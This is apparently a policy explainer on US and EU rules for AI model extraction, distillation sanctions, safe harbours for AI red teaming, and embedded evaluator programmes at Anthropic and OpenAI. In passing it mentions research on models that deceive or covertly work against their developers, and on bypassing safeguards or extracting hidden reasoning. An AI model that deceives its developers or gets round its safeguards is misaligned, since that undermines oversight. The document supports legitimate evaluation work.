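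The scale of querying matters only as evidence of its purpose. Officials may infer that somebody is building another model from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, a focus on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Many audits would look similar in their queries and their focus on particular capabilities. An auditor who doesn't train a model hasn't committed an attack, but might have trouble convincing the government of that.

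### Three actors under the bill

The government could list or sanction only an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. The term covers people and organisations based in a country of concern, subsidiaries of companies based there, and anyone acting under their direction. The countries of concern are China and Russia, plus any others under US arms embargoes that the government designates. The term also covers any other foreign person who carries out or attempts a model extraction attack, so a university in Canada could become an entity of concern by training a surrogate.

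| Actor | Follows the owner's rules | Breaks a ban on training or gets round access controls |
|---|---|---|
| US university training a surrogate | No attack | An attack, but the government can't list or sanction the university under the bill |
| Foreign academic training a surrogate | No attack | An attack; the government can list and sanction the academic |
| Foreign company training a product | No attack | An attack; the government can list and sanction the company |

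The bill would still affect the American university somewhat. It would create a confidential channel for companies to report attacks to the Commerce Department, and it doesn't limit those reports to attacks by foreigners. It also doesn't define "United States person", which could matter to a foreign doctoral student working on the surrogate.

Whether an academic in Toronto could train a surrogate without it counting as an attack could depend on which model it imitates. OpenAI's terms would probably allow an unreleased surrogate of GPT, but the same project could count as an attack on Claude if the academic lacked the permission that Anthropic's usage policy has required. An academic in Beijing would have to bypass Anthropic's geographic restrictions to use Claude at all, so training even a small surrogate of it for a safety paper would count as an attack.

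Alibaba's conduct, as Anthropic describes it, easily fits the definition. SenseTime's conduct is harder to classify because the company allegedly bought saved conversations from data vendors. The definition requires querying, so a buyer that neither queried Claude nor directed anyone else to do so might fall outside it. The bill separately targets "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly give entities of concern access to accounts that the model owner's location rules deny them. This covers many proxy services, but it does not clearly cover a vendor that sells only transcripts.

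Most cases therefore depend on whether the model's owner gave permission. Purpose matters only in whether the user is building or improving another model, and the bill treats a surrogate model built for an audit the same as a commercial rival. Nationality determines who can face penalties.

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but objects to basing federal sanctions on terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often, and ban some conduct that poses little security risk. A company could also widen the law's reach by editing its terms. Maldonado would instead require intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities. CNAS's proposed definition requires extraction "at scale" for a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction or direction. Under either definition,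 the Toronto academic could openly train a surrogate without being classed as an attacker.

A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the bill's entities of concern are foreign people and organisations based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or acting for companies there. NIST's director could designate others.

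### From assessment to sanctions

H.R. 8283 gives the government 180 days after enactment to determine which entities of concern have carried out attacks and which run fraudulent account networks. The assessment must also cover their methods, any help from foreign governments, the strengths and weaknesses of ways to detect attacks, and the damage done. A report to Congress is due 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

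Just Security hopes the assessment will establish how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation, which the public evidence doesn't show. The bill doesn't explicitly require this. Its closest requirement is to assess the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, and officials could meet this with a rough estimate.

The government must then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of the people and organisations it has identified as conducting or directing attacks in the past year. It can't reveal a company's confidential information without the company's permission. The bill sets no procedure for contesting a listing. Maldonado fears that organisations could be harmed by being wrongly listed on opaque evidence, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. This is a reasonable demand, because the agencies' September advisory contained impossible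 dates.

The bill then requires a committee of agencies to vote, within 210 days of enactment, on whether to add the attackers and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List. Foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The vote covers only attacks that happen after the initial assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the vote will cover only the next 30 days of attacks, and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. The department could still use its existing powers against the companies behind those campaigns.

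CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items, so an American company might still be free to answer queries from a developer on the Entity List. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, therefore overstates what the list can do when it says the bill closes a loophole that lets China get round chip export controls by distilling American models.

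The bill's strongest penalty is optional. The president may use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block all of an attacker's property and transactions under American control, with exceptions such as food, medicine and humanitarian aid. Unlike the committee's vote, these sanctions could apply to past attacks. Just Security argues that the president should have this discretion because an offer to hold back sanctions gives a Chinese developer a reason to stop.

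CNAS wants the president to act under the same emergency law without waiting for Congress. It proposes starting with full sanctions on the proxy operators and a ban on American companies providing AI and cloud services to the Chinese developers. If the developers kept extracting models, they would face full sanctions too. They already use false identities to reach Claude, so the service ban would do little to stop that unless American companies got better at recognising them. The ban could hurt the developers more by cutting off computing services they buy openly.

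### The case for sanctions and the case for restraint

Supporters argue that companies can't stop the campaigns alone, because banned developers buy new accounts and each American company sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own systems. Sanctions would penalize developers in a way that account bans don't and, unlike the lawsuits discussed earlier, wouldn't depend on a Chinese court enforcing an American judgment.

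Some supporters exaggerate how much the copying saves. Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that China can stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5% to 10% as much. That would cut spending by a factor of 10 to 20, but Epoch AI thought that distillation probably cuts compute by less than a factor of 10.

CNAS also points to military use of Chinese models. It says a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is a good reason for the United States to care how capable those models are, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to them.

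Sanctions would also burden American companies that have not copied any models. Industry groups have raised concerns about compliance costs for cloud providers, which would have to check whether their customers and partners had ties to a listed developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Chinese open-weight models on their clouds. Full sanctions could affect payments, hosting and licences, and Just Security says they would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on those models. A start-up that had already downloaded Qwen might not know whether it could keep using the model or install an update. Just Security recommends giving firms time to adjust and issuing general licences, which allow specified transactions to continue.

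Sanctions on named companies might also have limited benefit, because a model that others have already downloaded can't be withdrawn. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese developers spread to others through published techniques and open weights. Just Security, however, treats this spread as a reason to act quickly.

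People who urge restraint, such as Lambert and Sokhansanj, mostly object to the fraudulent access, not to distillation. Sokhansanj would rely on existing anti-hacking law, but Maldonado thinks that law probably can't cope with coordinated campaigns linked to a state. Objecting to fraud is compatible with sanctioning companies that use thousands of false accounts, but much harder to reconcile with a law that could put a foreign academic on a public list of attackers for breaking a company's terms.

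### What companies may tell each other about suspects

Companies could catch more extraction campaigns by sharing information, but antitrust law makes their lawyers cautious. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers, or that exchange sensitive business information, can be accused of restricting competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the antitrust rules was limiting what they shared about distillation.

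Just Security argues that narrow sharing of security information between companies would probably survive an antitrust challenge in court, because judges would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. It calls on the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say so publicly, as they did in 2014 for information about cybersecurity threats. Congress then exempted that kind of sharing from antitrust law in 2015. H.R. 8283 gives companies a way to report attacks to the government, but it has no antitrust exemption for sharing information with each other.

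The Stored Communications Act also restricts when a provider can disclose its customers' messages and records. One exception allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, but it is legally unsettled whether this covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants guidance confirming that companies may share information that doesn't reveal a message's content, such as account details, network addresses and hashes of prompts.

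CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, modelled on one that technology companies use to remove terrorist material. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but the code doesn't directly reveal the text. Matching or similar hashes from different companies would indicate a distillation campaign.

Researchers who compare models would produce the same matches. An auditor who sends the same 5,000 loan applications to Claude, GPT and Gemini would create 5,000 matching hashes at all three companies. Running a standard benchmark on all three would also create matches. CNAS would not extend the legal protection for sharing to personal information about legitimate users, but that only helps if the companies can already tell who is legitimate.

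A shared blocklist would also make each mistake do more harm. Suppose four companies each wrongly ban 1% of auditors, independently of one another. If they keep their bans to themselves, an auditor has about a 4% chance of losing access to at least one company and almost no chance of losing access to all four. If every company automatically adopts the others' bans, the chance of losing all four rises to about 4%. The companies could avoid much of this harm by checking their own records when they find a match, before banning anyone.

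## Safe harbours, research access and what outsiders may do

An honest auditor who breaks an AI company's terms can lose their account and may fear a lawsuit. Researchers have asked the companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to close accounts or sue over good-faith research. The largest companies have done less to offer this protection than to expand access through agreements, in which they choose the researchers and set the conditions.

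### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two promises to researchers who follow the companies' rules for reporting flaws. A company would not sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour), and it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The researchers withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how common suspensions were. The researchers also said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence came from people who had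 gone ahead with safety research, so it left out anyone too worried to start.

A company that made the legal promise would agree to:

- bring no claim against researchers for getting round technical protections
- treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law
- waive any of its terms that forbid the research
- make it known that they acted in good faith if somebody else sues them

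In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Protection would depend on researchers' conduct rather than who they were, and the company could not be the only judge of their good faith. Anthropic and Meta had reserved "sole discretion" over this in their policies at the time. The protection would cover a researcher who found ways to extract Claude's reasoning and reported them to Anthropic, but not a developer who used those methods to collect training data.

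A company can apply that test to a lawsuit, but it often has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues proposed two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's API keys, and answer for any misuse. Or the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

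Vetting researchers in advance has the same drawback for audits as identity checks, because the company can use the research key to identify their queries. An auditor would need to repeat some of the queries from an ordinary account, and the safe harbour would have to cover that account too. Appeals avoid this problem, but they can take too long to be useful for a study.

Longpre and colleagues don't mention extraction or surrogates in the promises they drafted. The promises cover research into a system's behaviour, which seems to include training a surrogate to look for a hidden penalty in a credit model. A company might still refuse, because a surrogate still works after the study ends. It could address this by requiring researchers to delete the surrogate, as Carlini and colleagues deleted their data after recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models.

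A company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw. That definition clearly covers finding a way into other customers' accounts, but it less clearly covers testing whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice.

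### What companies have promised since

OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Academic work that used a surrogate to find dangerous behaviour might qualify as safety research. But OpenAI's business terms ban "model extraction", so relying on this without asking the company would be unwise. The safe harbours at Anthropic and Meta covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

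More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The brief says that few companies give safety researchers concrete protection, and that the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't let researchers bypass a model's safeguards even to assess national security threats. The Federation of American Scientists has published a memo asking the US government to support a safe harbour.

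*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It proposed a standard report form, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected. The centre would help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works against another's.

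In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published standard wording for companies that want to authorise and protect good-faith AI research. The wording also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. It is voluntary, so researchers have to check whether the company they are studying has adopted it.

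Companies also pay for some reports through bug bounties. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems covers model answers that expose its proprietary reasoning, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. This is a real change from 2024, when OpenAI threatened to cut off users who tried to get at o1's reasoning. But the bounty rewards people for reporting a leak, which doesn't necessarily allow them to collect thousands of reasoning traces and study them.

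The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the broadest promise of access. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including to reasoning traces and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for models that are no riskier than one already assessed.

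Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, except that the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it has published. The code also focuses on large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons. A student who audits ChatGPT for gender bias without an invitation gets no clear protection from it. The code also doesn't give anyone permission to train a surrogate.

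### The Copyright Office and the ban on bypassing technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024). Supporters of AI research requested an exemption for studies of AI systems' "trustworthiness", including whether the systems produce sexually explicit or infringing material.

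The Office refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the subject was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed and supported one modelled on the existing exemption for security research.

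Perlmutter was right that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't have solved the main problem, because it wouldn't have restored an auditor's account after a company closed it. It also wouldn't have affected claims for breach of contract or under the CFAA.

The refusal offers researchers some comfort, because Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. If so, the researchers didn't need an exemption. But a company can still claim that such research violates section 1201 and leave a court to decide. Four months after the refusal, OpenEvidence accused Pathway of bypassing technical locks by questioning OpenEvidence's chatbot, and the case ended without a ruling on the point. An exemption would have given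 honest researchers a quick answer to such a claim. Supporters can petition again for the next round of exemptions, due in 2027.

### Sandvig v. Barr

Auditors have had more success with the CFAA. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), university researchers wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create fake job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. They asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them for this would violate their right to free speech.

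Judge John Bates decided that the planned research wouldn't be a crime, because breaking a public website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. He reasoned that otherwise each website owner could define crimes by changing its terms. He therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such audits. A year later the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren*.

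The planned audit closely resembles sending a lender's model invented loan applications, so the ruling helps anyone doing that through an ordinary account. But it came from a trial court, whose decisions other judges needn't follow, and it concerned prosecution by the government. A hiring site could still have closed the fake accounts or sued for breach of contract.

### Working inside the companies

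Researchers who get a company's agreement avoid most of these legal questions. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for deception and hacking ability, among other things. Companies also run programmes that give selected academics credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues reported that some applicants never heard back, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped.

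In autumn 2026 two companies offered more. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It compared these outsiders to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

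A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether models work covertly against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses models' inner workings. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
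|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with access; over 11 weeks' work for the first report | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| What they can see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | A few models, at least one of them internal, with full reasoning traces; selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
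| What the company can remove from reports | Sensitive information in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Can they explain how this affected their conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's first report shows what outsiders can learn from such access. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted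 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An outsider with only an API key could test each new model but couldn't learn how much AI had contributed to its development.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves and have to trust METR's judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a worry that also motivates its defences against distillation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which is much better than silent editing.

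Critics found OpenAI's arrangements more limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

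Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

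### Invited and uninvited research

Invited evaluators can see far more than people who only send queries. Transluce will read the full reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from its customers, and Apollo can compare a model at different stages of training. With this evidence, evaluators may be able to tell why a model behaves as it does, whereas researchers can only form hypotheses about this from a surrogate trained on the model's answers.

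An uninvited auditor is more independent than one the company invites. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce and METR have reduced the conflict of interest by taking no payment except the computing they need for the work. Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Still, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

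Governments could choose the evaluators instead. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, even if the developer objects. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Someone who queries a model through an ordinary account can publish without showing the company a draft, though the company may then close the account. An embedded evaluator keeps access but has to submit the report for redaction. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

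Access by agreement also leaves most people out. OpenAI is unlikely to let a journalist, a graduate student or a small university abroad work inside the company. These outsiders often ask different questions. They have tested whether a proxy service really sells GPT-5 and how a risk score treats Black defendants, while the embedded teams concentrate on deception, sabotage and the speed of AI research. Some problems are visible only to ordinary customers. For example, an evaluator with special access may never receive the altered answers that the US agencies want companies to give suspected distillers.

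Google has tried an arrangement that gives it less control over the test. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested a Gemini model with questions that Google never saw, and AVERI never saw the model's weights. Both sides approved the code in advance, then loaded the encrypted questions and weights into secure hardware, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google therefore couldn't prepare for the questions, as companies can in most audits by agreement. But AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and the public got no safety score, so outsiders learned more about the method than about Gemini.

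### What outsiders may do now

The table lists the contract terms and laws that apply to an outsider in late 2026. The provider terms are those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, except in the last row. "Unsettled" means courts haven't decided the point or lawyers disagree about it. The table is general information, not legal advice. The answer in a real case may depend on the country, the contract and how the researcher got access.

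| Activity | Provider terms | US law | EU law | Safer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation | Generally allowed through the API; bans on getting round safeguards still apply, and Google restricts analysis of answers that use its search engine | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Use a paid API account in your own name |
| Bulk querying | Allowed through the API within its limits; scripts on the consumer websites break the terms | Usually lawful with valid access. Unsettled: when a bot takes so much that it becomes an improper means of getting a trade secret. Getting round a ban may violate the CFAA | Usually lawful with valid access; getting past a security measure may be a crime | Tell the provider in advance and send no more queries than the study needs |
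| Publishing transcripts | Generally allowed; customers hold whatever rights exist in the output | Model-written text probably has no copyright, but passages copied from books may | Similar, and data protection law covers personal information | Remove personal data and long copied passages; report dangerous flaws first |
| Training an unreleased surrogate | Unsettled at OpenAI and Google; Anthropic has required permission | Probably no copyright infringement. Unsettled: whether copyright law overrides a contractual ban | Unsettled: whether the right to test a product covers a remote service. A contractual ban may be easier to enforce than in the US | Get written permission, or study an open-weight model |
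| Releasing the surrogate | Riskier, because other people could use it to compete with the provider | As above, with a stronger claim that the provider lost business | As above; a large general-purpose model may also bring duties under the AI Act | Publish the findings and let reviewers inspect the surrogate privately |
| Training a competing product | Banned by all three | Breach of contract if the ban is valid, which is unsettled; false identities or stolen keys add serious risks | Breach of contract, subject to national law | Use a teacher whose licence allows it |
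| Seeking hidden instructions or reasoning | Generally banned as reverse engineering, except where a bounty or safe harbour allows it | Unsettled: whether this is lawful reverse engineering, theft of a trade secret or bypassing a technical lock | Unsettled: whether a contract can forbid it | Report through a bug bounty, or get access by agreement |
| Distilling an open-weight model | Depends on the licence; DeepSeek's R1 allows it, and Llama's licence sets conditions on the new model's name | Lawful if the licence allows it. Unsettled: whether the weights have copyright | Much the same; people who hold a copy may have stronger rights to study it | Keep a copy of the licence and a record of where the data came from |

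If Congress passed the model theft bill, H.R. 8283, it would change the American rules on training surrogate models, because training one in breach of a provider's ban would count as an attack.

Auditors can often avoid the uncertain rows. For example, they can test a lender's model with paired applications without training a surrogate model. A surrogate is more useful when auditors don't know which factors to test, but even then they may be able to train it on public records, as Tan and colleagues did, without agreeing to the provider's terms.
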